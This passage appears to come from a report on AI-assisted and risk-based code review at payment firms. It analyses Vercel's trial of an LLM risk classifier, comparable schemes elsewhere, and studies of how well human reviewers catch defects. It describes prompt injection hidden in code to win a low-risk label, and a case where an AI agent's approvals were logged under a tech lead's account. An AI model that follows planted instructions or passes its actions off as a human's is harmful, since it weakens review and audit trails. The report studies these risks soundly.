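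*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes the trial. (A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code for several products.) The report is not neutral, because Taylor, Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance, helped design the scheme, and the company sells AI tools to developers. However, it includes enough numbers for outsiders to check the reasoning.

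Before the trial, a person had to approve every pull request in the repository, which received more than 400 a week. A change took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. Reviewers left no comment on 52% of the changes they approved, and they approved 18% in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues go too far in concluding that mandatory review was already "theater". A careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a correct change, and five minutes is ample for a one-line edit. Authors may also take more care when they know that a colleague will read their work, an effect that comment counts don't measure.

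### Two labels and two hard rules

Vercel's classifier instructs Gemini, Google's language model, to read the changed lines, title and description of each pull request and label the change high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes include those to payments, security, data integrity, infrastructure and authentication, which is how a service checks who its users are. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and new features that are still switched off. The model has to quote the relevant lines and explain its reasoning before labeling the change. Each assessment costs about five cents.

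Two rules override the model. Any change to 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and a person must always review changes to files that a team has reserved in CODEOWNERS, a list of who is responsible for which code. Like Coinbase's repository matrix, the second rule depends on where the change is. In the first section's example, where the settlement run uses a dashboard's date function, this rule would require review of changes to that function only if somebody had already noticed the connection and listed the file.

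Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards the high-risk label, because a needless review does much less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reads. However, if the classifier finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines, it labels the change low-risk. This default is a weakness when the danger lies outside those lines. For example, an edit to the date function would contain nothing about payments, so the classifier would have no line to quote as evidence of risk.

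The classifier also reads text controlled by the author of the change, who could hide instructions to it in the code. Vercel removes invisible characters, never lets the agent approve changes from first-time contributors, and tests each new version of the classifier against three such attacks. An attacker would want a high-risk change labelled low-risk, although Phamous and colleagues write that the worst outcome of a successful attack is the approval of one low-risk change. At a payment company, such mislabelling would weaken the separation of duties, because a dishonest developer could perhaps reword a high-risk change until the classifier labelled it low-risk.

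### Three phases, with limits set in advance

In the first phase, the classifier labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. Vercel spent about three weeks revising the classifier's instructions until the labels matched the company's judgement of risk closely enough. In the second phase, engineers saw each label with the reasons for it and could report mistakes, which Vercel then added to the classifier's tests. In the third phase, the agent approved low-risk changes itself, while high-risk changes still needed a person. Engineers could ask for human review of any change.

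Vercel decided beforehand to stop the trial if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the engineers turned against the scheme. Setting these limits in advance kept the company from excusing bad results later, but they were generous. Under the 5.1% limit, the trial could have continued even if Vercel had reverted 34 of the 671 changes that eventually skipped review. Vercel judged the final result against a stricter limit of 1%, or six reverts.

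### What happened

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without human review. They reverted 2 (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that a person reviewed. Rollbacks of the live service fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to a change the agent had approved.

The headline figure of 58% is hard to derive from these counts. The 671 changes that skipped review were 57% of low-risk changes. Vercel also reports on 261 high-risk changes, and if those came from the same period, the 671 were only 46% of all changes. The 58% may describe a later period, after more engineers had stopped asking for reviews.

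Changes merged much faster, in 10.9 hours on average, and the number merged per author rose from 2.6 to 3.8 a week. The busiest time for merging moved from the afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m., and more merges happened at weekends. At a payment company, this shift could mean changes go live when fewer people are around to notice a fault.

The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, which makes the trial relevant to the first section's question of whether people find more defects when they have less to read. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The lighter load may have caused that increase, but the classifier had also begun to post a warning on each high-risk change, which could prompt reviewers to write about security regardless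 of their workload. Vercel does not report how many of the concerns were justified. Despite the lighter load, reviewers rubber-stamped high-risk changes almost as often as before (11.9%, down from 12.4%).

One rollback during the trial was linked to an incident. The change affected redirects, which send a visitor from one web address to another. The classifier had labelled it high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Phamous and colleagues reasonably present this as a success for the classifier, but the case is also awkward for risk-based review, because the policy depends on people catching defects in the changes it sends them.

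### What zero reverts in 671 can show

A perfect record over a limited number of changes does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each change has a chance p of being reverted, the chance of seeing no reverts in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the solution is close to

p = 3 ÷ n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. Here it gives 3 ÷ 671, or about 0.45%. Phamous and colleagues use a more cautious formula and get 0.6%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate near 0.5%, or about 50 reverts in every 10,000 unreviewed changes. That is still low, and well within Vercel's 1% limit.

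The comparison between the two groups is much weaker. There were only two reverts among all 1,184 low-risk changes. If they had fallen on changes at random, the chance that both would land in the reviewed group is

(513 ÷ 1,184) × (512 ÷ 1,183) ≈ 0.19.

This is also the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts. If review had no effect on reverts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

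Phamous and colleagues do not argue that skipping review makes code safer. They write that it "made no measurable difference", which is true, but a trial of this size could measure only a very large difference. The usual formula for the number of changes needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two revert rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. To detect a doubling from 0.39% to 0.78%, Vercel would need about 6,000 changes in each group. At 58% of 400 pull requests a week, it would take about six months to collect the unreviewed ones.

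The absence of reverts among the unreviewed changes is evidence against a revert rate as high as 0.78%. But the 0.39% rate for reviewed changes is based on only two reverts, and the true rate could be much lower. Suppose the true rates were 0.15% with review and 0.3% without it, so that skipping review doubled the number of bad changes. A trial like Vercel's would still find no reverts among the unreviewed changes about 13% of the time.

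### Who chose the reviewed changes, and what a revert misses

Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes its control group, but they are low-risk changes that people reviewed voluntarily, and Vercel did not assign them at random. If engineers asked for review of the changes they felt least sure about, the reviewed group was riskier from the start, and review may have prevented reverts that would not appear in the comparison. Some teams like to review each other's work, which would make the groups more alike. Vercel could have avoided the problem by randomly choosing which low-risk changes needed a reviewer.

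Meta has run a randomised trial of extra review for high-risk changes, rather than less review for low-risk ones. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, studied more than 15,000 changes that a risk model had placed in the riskiest 5%. For a random selection of them, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and warned developers who tried to merge without approval from that person or another expert. Developers could override the warning if they gave a reason. The changes with an extra reviewer drew more comments and revisions, and the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. Review time rose by only 0.45%. This is good evidence that extra review alters risky changes, although a lower risk score does not necessarily mean fewer defects. It also shows that a large company can randomise review without slowing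 its developers much.

A revert count also misses defects that nobody notices. Customers would complain about a broken sign-up button at Vercel and an engineer would revert the change, but a payment system that rounds a fee the wrong way keeps running, and the error may surface only when an accountant compares the totals months later. The count also leaves out faults that engineers fix with a new change, as they often do, and any that appear after the trial ends. A payment company that repeated the trial would also need to count later fixes, accounting discrepancies and customer refunds, and could have people read a random sample of the unreviewed changes.

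### The risky changes that get a low-risk label

The classifier labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high-risk. The other 7% and 8% could merge without human review unless one of the hard rules applied, though engineers could still ask for a review. If they did so as often as for other low-risk changes, about 4.6% of all security changes would merge without review (8% × 57%). Vercel gives no comparable figures for payments or authentication, the areas that would matter most to a financial firm.

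Meta has published more about how well a model can predict which changes will cause trouble. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company has tried to reduce risk during busy periods, such as the days around Black Friday. At first its release engineering team decided what to freeze, but this did not work at Meta's scale, so the company left the decision to individual engineers. Later it had experts list the sensitive parts of the code and froze every change to them. The lists needed constant updating and were imprecise, since even a new comment in a sensitive file counted as dangerous. Coinbase's matrix is probably imprecise too, since it grades whole repositories.

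Meta replaced the lists with a statistical model that uses roughly a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touches, how well the author knows them and whether the code belongs to a critical service. Abreu and colleagues then trained language models on past changes, each labeled by whether it had caused a severe incident. Unlike the statistical model, these took the code itself as input. The researchers measured how many severe incidents Meta would have avoided by holding back the changes each model scored highest. Holding back 5% of changes at random would avoid 5% of incidents.

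| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The last row matters most for risk-based review. Even with the better model, about 11% of severe incidents came from the half of changes that looked safest. If a company stopped reviewing that half, and incidents are a fair guide to defects in general, then s in the first section's formula would be 11%. With reviewers who find half the defects they are shown, the share that escapes would be

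1 − (1 − 0.11) × 0.5 ≈ 56%,

compared with 50% under full review. The two policies would draw level if the lighter load raised the reviewers' detection rate from 50% to about 56%. That is a small improvement to ask for in return for half the reading, and it is a stronger argument for risk-based review than Vercel's revert counts.

However, Meta trained its models on incidents that happened after human review. Any serious defects that reviewers caught in changes that looked safe would therefore be missing from the training data. A company that stopped reviewing such changes would let these defects through, so the true s could be higher than 11%.

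Adams and colleagues report that before Meta merges a change without human review, a second AI system must read the code and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. The score must also fall among the safest 50% for trusted automated sources, 20% for other automated sources and, by default, 5% for code that people wrote. The limits are looser for automated sources because much of their work is repetitive, such as deleting unused code in thousands of places, and some sources must first go 60 days without causing an incident. Meta has merged 331,720 changes through this system, almost 500 times as many as Vercel merged without human review. That sample is large enough to largely rule out luck, but it still contains only the changes that the filters selected as safest.

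A score for code changes also misses harm from other sources. Meta (2025) reports that changes to configuration, the settings a program reads when it runs, are another large cause of its incidents, and that it has begun building separate models for them. At a payment company, configuration may include a table of fees or spending limits, so a developer who enters a fee of 20% instead of 2.0% can overcharge every customer without changing any code.

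### One very large loss

As noted in the first section, rare disasters can account for most of the average loss in finance, and a trial of a few hundred changes will probably not include one.

Suppose a payment company merges 10,000 low-risk changes without human review and saves $100 on each, or $1 million in total. Suppose also that one change in 10,000 contains a fault that will cost $10 million, and that reviewers would have found 30% of such faults. Review would then have prevented an average loss of $3 million, so the company loses $2 million more than it saves by skipping it. A trial of 671 changes would have a 94% chance of including no such fault. By the rule of three, the company would have to watch 30,000 changes for a 95% chance of encountering at least one.

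These numbers are invented, and they would be far too pessimistic for a marketing site. Vercel's result applies best to code that cannot affect the movement of money, for instance because it runs on separate machines and has no access to the payment database. The worst possible loss from such code is limited, even if a classifier mislabels it. The result applies poorly to a repository that mixes user-interface code with settlement code and relies on a classifier to tell them apart.

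### Intercom and Assembled

Other software companies also let AI approve some changes without human review. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, AI agents alone approve more than 19% of pull requests, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Several agents separately check each change for such things as its logic, its safety and whether it does what the author intended. In one test, the system flagged a single line of new on-screen text. Intercom's engineers assumed the flag was a mistake, but the text contradicted a rule that another part of the program enforced. A human reviewer would probably have missed the contradiction. The case shows that a change of wording, which Vercel and Coinbase both rate as low-risk, can be wrong because of code elsewhere in the program.

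Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 changes and reverted none of them. By the rule of three, the true revert rate could still be almost 3%.

Intercom's larger comparison is between AI and human authors, so it doesn't show who should approve changes. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-authored changes to backend code, which runs on the company's servers, and 5.39% of human-authored ones. For frontend code, which runs on the customer's device, the figures were 0.22% and 2.00%. A person may have reviewed many of the AI-authored changes, since agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests and AI alone approves only about a fifth.

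The size and kind of change may also explain much of the gap. Suppose engineers revert 0.3% of small changes and 6% of large ones, whoever wrote them. If 95% of AI's changes are small and only 15% of people's are, the revert rates are about 0.6% for AI and 5.1% for people. These are close to Intercom's backend figures, even though AI and people in this example do equally well on the same task. Such a wide gap requires a very uneven split, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, people now write few of the company's changes, and these may well be the hard ones. Intercom's system also does not approve large changes, which keeps them out of the group that merges without human review.

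Assembled, which also sells customer-support software, interprets its figures more cautiously. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that automatic approvals reached 43% of merges within three weeks of the full launch, while the revert rate stayed at 0.8%. Wang warns that the period is too short to be conclusive because customers take time to report bugs. Two AI systems from different developers review each change, and a third decides whether to approve it. The policy excludes changes to authentication, billing and permissions, and any change of 1,000 lines or more. Each attempt costs about $3.57, roughly 66 times as much as a Vercel assessment, which only assigns a label.

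Wang also noticed that engineers began to shape their changes to suit the policy. Much of this was useful, such as splitting up large changes and attaching evidence that the code worked. But Wang adds that if a policy is too loose, people will send work through it because nobody looks closely. A classifier may therefore be less accurate once engineers have a reason to want the low-risk label than it was in a silent first phase like Vercel's.

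### Classifiers at payment companies

Adyen, a payment processor, is testing a similar classifier to help reviewers decide where to concentrate. Adyen's technology chief, Tom Adams (2026), describes the pilot in *AI in our development lifecycle*. AI labels every change low, medium, high or unknown risk, based on criteria that include how likely a fault is, whether the change affects critical payment flows and whether the company could reverse it. People stay involved in checking, so a wrong label leads to a hasty review instead of none, which is the main danger in Vercel's approach. But Adyen's approach saves less time, and reviewers who trust the labels may barely read the changes marked low. The "unknown" label is a sensible addition, since Vercel's classifier has to call a change low-risk when it finds no evidence either way.

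Other financial firms have kept a human approver even for small changes. At Checkout.com, another payment processor, an AI agent opens 18% of pull requests. Asher (2026), in *How Agent HAL has become a core part of how Checkout.com ships*, writes that each one needs a named approver, who cannot be someone who described the task. Asher also warns that engineers who trust the agent may start to approve its changes with little scrutiny, and argues that keeping changes small helps prevent this. At the payment company Airwallex, agents submit their work for human review, and had more than 3,700 changes merged in March 2026. Monzo's *Building Agent Chip* describes an agent that writes about 10% of the British bank's merged pull requests. Non-engineers can use it to correct wording or fix small annoyances, but an engineer still reviews and merges these changes, although Vercel's agent would approve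 changes of this sort by itself.

A financial firm can also drop human review unintentionally. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Adam Manji, reports a case at Bashi AI, the financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. Of 263 merges that required a second person's approval, 71 had only an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub, which hosted the code, recorded these approvals as Manji's, and Manji had kept no record of which ones were personal decisions. A comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes like Vercel's, if based on those records, would have counted all 71 as reviewed by a person.

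## What studies of reviewers show about the defects they catch and miss

Coinbase, Stripe and Vercel rely on people to catch defects in at least their riskiest changes, but none has published a detection rate. Researchers outside finance have studied reviewers more closely. Some use the public records of open-source projects to count what reviewers did. These counts measure how active reviewers are, but not how many defects they missed, because nobody knows how many the changes contained. Others plant defects in a change and ask developers to review it, which gives a detection rate, though under artificial conditions.

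### How people review machine-written changes

Most machine-written changes in public projects have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to reasonably popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 20,621 (61%). Of the 12,975 with a review, agents alone reviewed 7,625 (59%), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10%), and both took part in 4,034 (31%). The records therefore show a person taking part in the review of 5,350 pull requests, or 16% of the total.

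That figure probably understates human oversight. Duma and colleagues count a change as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, but a maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting, much as Vercel's reviewers often approved changes without comment. Projects also differ in how often people review changes. Among projects that received both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Maintainers there seem to have reviewed both kinds about equally often, although the comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

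In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written pull requests. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may just be passing on an error message. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues class as human review include "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". A payment company that had to prove a second person examined a change could not do so by counting comments.

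Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each attached to particular lines of code. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have read it more closely, but the code may also have been worse, or agents may have misunderstood the replies. Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) involved a person reviewing an agent's code, and the data exclude approvals given without comment because every conversation begins with a comment.

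Zhong and colleagues also found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those that AI agents made. These rates measure how often developers acted on suggestions, not what share of the defects reviewers found. If a change contains ten defects and the reviewer points out only one, which the author fixes, the adoption rate is 100% but the detection rate is 10%. A suggestion to rename a variable also counts as much as one that prevents a double payment. The researchers count a comment as having led to a change only if the resulting code survived into the merged version, so they don't count a comment that exposes a fatal flaw and causes the author to abandon the pull request.

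Records of what happens after a merge are hard to interpret too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers followed AI-labelled changes with a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. They also followed AI-labelled changes with a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that the extra fixes came from busier developers rather than lax review. Once the researchers allowed for this, the remaining difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. They also lacked the data to tell whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

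### Whether scrutiny fades

A reviewer who rarely finds a defect has little reason to expect one in the next change. On the first section's assumptions (p = 0.5% and d = 30%), a reviewer finds a defect that the tests missed in 0.15% of changes, or about one in 670. A reviewer who checks ten changes a day would find one roughly every three months. Even conscientious reviewers could then start to rubber-stamp changes through habituation, the gradual loss of attention to something familiar.

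Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agents' pull requests. The records cover about seven months, ending in July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

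The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but still inspect the code as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less. This argument is unconvincing, because better code also leaves a reviewer less to comment on. Their better evidence is that approval rates rose with each reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the date, which counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved. But reviewers may also learn which tasks to give an agent, in which case the code they see would improve as they gained experience.

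*Habituation at the Gate* contains no measure of code quality, as its authors acknowledge, so it cannot show that reviewers caught a smaller share of defects over time. The reviewers were still checking changes in the last tenth of their reviews, when they approved only 42% of the time. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in a queue. At a payment company with a similar backlog, the warning sign would be long waits followed by quick approvals with few comments.

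Developers describe the opposite tendency when asked about their own habits. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. For an AI-authored change, 55.2% said that thinking through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for a human-authored one.

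The survey and the review records cover different people and periods, so they do not strictly conflict, and both may be right. A developer can sincerely demand more evidence from an agent and still skim the fortieth change of the week. Reviewers who rely on their own reasoning also need time to think, and a growing queue leaves them less of it.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey by Rahman and colleagues, is more useful as a guide to what makes a change reviewable. Reviewers wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. They did not reject changes merely because AI wrote them. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% pause their review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. Checkout.com's rule that each agent's change needs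 a named approver partly addresses this, but the approver may not be able to explain the code.

### Labels, complexity and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. If it were the main problem in code review, labeling code as machine-written would change what reviewers accept. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 385 participants, who each reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. The study varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI.

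Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label saying who wrote the revision had no statistically supported effect. The risk therefore seems to come from accepting any ready-made answer to a hard problem, regardless of its supposed author. This is a problem for a policy of reviewing only sensitive modules. Such a policy gives reviewers more time for matching engines and ledgers, but that code is often complex and the extra time does not simplify it.

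Other studies suggest that labels sometimes help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024), in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-written code. When told where the code came from, the developers searched and checked more and repaired it better. However, the sample was small, and repairing code is a different task from deciding whether to approve it. A single label can also hide how a change came about, since one pull request may combine human-written code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs.

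Telling reviewers who wrote a piece of code can change their choice without improving it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants chose between two security fixes, were told who had supposedly written each, and then chose again. Language models had written both. The experiment measures how much participants prefer a fix labeled as human-written, but not whether they would notice a flaw in either fix.

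Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they planted defects in an agent's pull request and counted how many of those defects human reviewers found. The available detection rates come from experiments that were not about machine-written code.

### How many planted defects reviewers find

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 participants to review a code change spanning five short files, with defects that could easily occur in a payment system. One file denied a promised 10% discount to customers at one membership level. In another, a missing line doubled the shipping charge for orders to the United Kingdom. Roughly half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw those two swapped.

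Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, planted a security vulnerability in a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 participants, the vulnerability was an SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker insert database commands into an ordinary input. For the other 66, the program failed to reject a negative number, which a user could exploit for gain. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

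*Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) reports on 48 participants who each reviewed three small changes to Apache Commons Lang, a library of Java functions. The defects in them were real, and the library's developers later fixed them. A tool showed 26 of the participants risk scores based on the experience of the change's author and the history of bugs in the code. The other 22 saw no scores.

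| Defect | Condition | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | File shown first | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Missing discount | File shown last | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping charge | File shown first | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Doubled shipping charge | File shown last | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| SQL injection | Before the warning | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| SQL injection | After the warning | 65 of 80 (81%) |
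| Negative number | Before the warning | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Negative number | After the warning | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Defects in the Java library | Without risk scores | 12% on average |
| Defects in the Java library | With risk scores | 30% on average |

The values of 30% and 50% assumed for d in the first section fall within this range. Rates at work could be lower. Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who spent less than ten minutes and left no remarks, and at a company such people would be the ones who approve changes with little or no review. Participants also had no queue of other changes waiting. But rates at work could also be higher, because participants had never seen the code before, whereas an engineer who has worked on a ledger for years knows what it should do.

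The share of defects that reviewers catch depends as much on the kind of defect as on the reviewer. Suppose 80% of the vulnerabilities in a company's changes are as recognisable as the SQL injection and 20% are like the negative number. At the rates before the warning, reviewers would find 56% of them. If automated scanners then removed most of the recognisable ones, leaving 20% recognisable and 80% like the negative number, the same reviewers would find only 30% of the remainder. The code would be safer overall, but human review would add less than its past record suggested. Something similar could happen if agents rarely make textbook mistakes but often misunderstand business rules.

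### Where reviewers look

A file's position affected whether participants found the missing discount, but the smaller gap for the shipping charge could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most (73%) thought the position of the discount error had made no difference to them.

Fregnan and colleagues found the same tendency in the records of open-source Java projects, where files shown later in a pull request received fewer comments. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (Shape of Code, 2022) reanalyzed their data and estimated that comments fell by around 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the tenth file would get about a fifth as many comments as the first (0.84⁹ ≈ 0.21).

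Most review tools list files alphabetically, so a payment company could improve its chances of catching ledger defects by listing the ledger files first. This would focus attention on the sensitive code without leaving anything unread. Telling reviewers to ignore the other files would be much more drastic. The 56 participants who saw the discount file first had two defects each to find, and they found 58 of the 112, or 52%. If they had read only the discount file and spotted its error just as often, they would have found 30%. Even if all of them had spotted it, they would have found only 50%.

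This counts both defects equally, but a defect in sensitive code usually costs more. Suppose the discount error costs ten times as much as the shipping error. Reading every file would then avoid 59% of the total loss. Reading only the discount file would avoid as much if the share of people who find the error there rose from 61% to 65%. A reviewer with four fewer files to read might well achieve that modest improvement. But the experiment did not test this, and the calculation depends on knowing beforehand which file holds the expensive defect.

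### Telling reviewers what to look for

Telling participants in Braz and colleagues' study that the code contained a vulnerability helped some of them find it on a second look. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 then found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. In all, 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability. Some lacked the knowledge, and others said they had not paid enough attention or had concentrated on something else.

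The change also contained an ordinary logic error, which 76 participants had found in their first review. Nobody found it in the second. Several people in the negative-number group had mistaken it for the vulnerability and stopped looking. These results don't prove that the warning narrowed people's attention, since those who could easily find the error had already done so, and others may not have bothered to report an ordinary bug. Still, a reviewer told to look for theft in a ledger may pay less attention to a rounding mistake.

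A general instruction to focus on security may also work, and companies can give it truthfully, unlike a warning that every change contains a vulnerability. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 participants to different instructions. Those told to focus on security were at least eight times more likely to detect vulnerabilities than those given no such instruction. Adding a checklist made no further difference.

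The "eight times" figure probably overstates the practical gain. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues described the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found than the negative number, although 65% of participants found the first and 21% found the second. They were comparing odds, the number of people who found a defect divided by the number who missed it. If the eightfold figure is also a ratio of odds, it could mean a rise from 20% to 67%, which would still be a large gain for one sentence of instruction. A company could add such a sentence to every review of code that stores keys or handles payments, though reviewers may stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

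Edmundson and colleagues (2013) asked people to look specifically for security problems in web applications that contained SQL injection vulnerabilities. Braz and colleagues describe the reviewers' effectiveness as relatively low. This suggests that reviewers miss many vulnerabilities even when told to look for them in code that has them, which matters for a company that has specialists read only its sensitive modules. Still, Braz and colleagues also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

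Several reviewers can make up for the low detection rate of one. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites an objection that this makes manual review expensive and perhaps impractical. If each reviewer independently had a 21% chance of spotting the negative number, the chance that at least one of three would spot it is

1 − (1 − 0.21)³ ≈ 51%.

Real reviewers often miss the same things for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. A company that reviews only its sensitive code can more easily assign a second and third reader, and would benefit most from readers with different knowledge, such as a security specialist and an accountant.

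Comments from an earlier reviewer can also direct attention. In a study by Spadini and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Fregnan and colleagues, a comment pointing out one bug reminded later reviewers of a type of bug that they would not normally look for. Spadini and colleagues had expected the comment to make reviewers look for similar bugs and overlook others, but this did not happen. The study had 85 participants, including 57 practitioners, according to *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024).

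This result is mildly reassuring for Block, where AI agents report on each change before a person approves it. A specific finding in a payments module will not necessarily distract the approver from the rest of the module. But the experiment used comments that identified a real bug, and did not test how people respond to a report with no findings.

### Risk scores for the reviewer

The experiment by Yu, Cogo and colleagues comes closest to a test of risk-based review. Of the 26 participants who saw risk scores, 13 found at least one known defect, compared with 5 of the 22 who did not see the scores. Reviewers could learn from the scores, for example, that an inexperienced author had changed a function with a history of bugs, but not which lines were faulty.

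The evidence is weaker than the jump from 12% to 30% suggests. The researchers had calculated that they needed 106 participants but got 48. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03) in a one-sided test, which checked whether the scores helped but not whether they did harm. Some of the defects were also very hard to find. Of the 16 people whose set included an error in handling unusual number formats, only four found any defect.

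Participants given risk scores still read all three changes, so the result supports giving reviewers information about risk, as Adyen's pilot does, more than it supports letting low-risk changes through unread. It also doesn't show whether a low score makes people careless. At a payment company, a reviewer might read an edit less carefully because an experienced engineer made it in a file with no history of bugs, even if the edit introduced a serious fault.

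Before building their tool, Yu, Cogo and colleagues tried an existing classifier that predicts which changes contain defects. It flagged 17% of the defective changes in one project and 12% in another. A company whose reviewers read only the flagged changes would have left more than 80% of the defective ones unread. The classifier was set to raise very few false alarms, and a looser setting would have caught more. Meta's models did much better at predicting severe incidents, so whether risk-based review works could depend on the quality of the classifier and the setting a company chooses.

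### What a reviewer of one module would miss

A reviewer who receives a whole change but concentrates on its sensitive files will probably miss more defects in the other files. The results on file position support this for at least one type of defect. So does the experiment by Braz and colleagues, whose participants failed to find the ordinary bug on their second look. Spadini and colleagues' result is evidence against this, so the loss is not inevitable. Its size in a ledger change is unknown, because no reviewers in these experiments were told that some files mattered and others did not.

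If a company assigns nobody to review a file, human review can find defects there only if someone happens to open it, for example while following a calculation through the ledger. No experiment here measured how often this happens. Vercel and Meta counted reverts and incidents among unreviewed changes, which shows some of the consequences but not how many defects a reviewer would have caught.

Defects can arise from the interaction between modules even when each module looks correct by itself. In the first section's example, a reviewer assigned only to settlement code would never receive the edit to the dashboard's date function, and a reviewer of the dashboard might see nothing wrong with it. The experiments described here provide little evidence about such defects. Fregnan and colleagues made sure their two faulty files were unconnected so that they could isolate the effect of position.

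Some evidence suggests that such defects are hard to find even when people can see all the relevant code. *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* describes an experiment with 50 developers in which Baum and colleagues studied the link between review performance and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. Fregnan and colleagues report that people with more working memory were better at finding defects that involve code in several places, but that working memory was only weakly linked to finding other defects. A reviewer of one module has less to keep in mind, but may also lack the code that would reveal the problem.

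Software can supply some of the missing context. Change impact analysis identifies which other parts of a program a change could affect. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues, with only 11 participants, in which reviewers who had a tool for this analysis worked quickly and found more bugs. A payment company that limits review to sensitive modules would still have good reason to use one, so that someone who understands settlement also reviews edits to the date function.

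No study found so far answers any of these questions inside a financial firm. None of the experiments varied how many other changes a reviewer had to read, so they don't show how much the detection rate would improve if reviewers no longer had to read the safe changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring reviewers' behavior locally, including whether they detect planted defects. A payment company could plant defects in a copy of its code that can never reach production, then give some engineers the whole change and others only the sensitive files. The defects could include some that appear only when two modules run together.

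## Three failures: Knight Capital, the Zengin network and Moonwell

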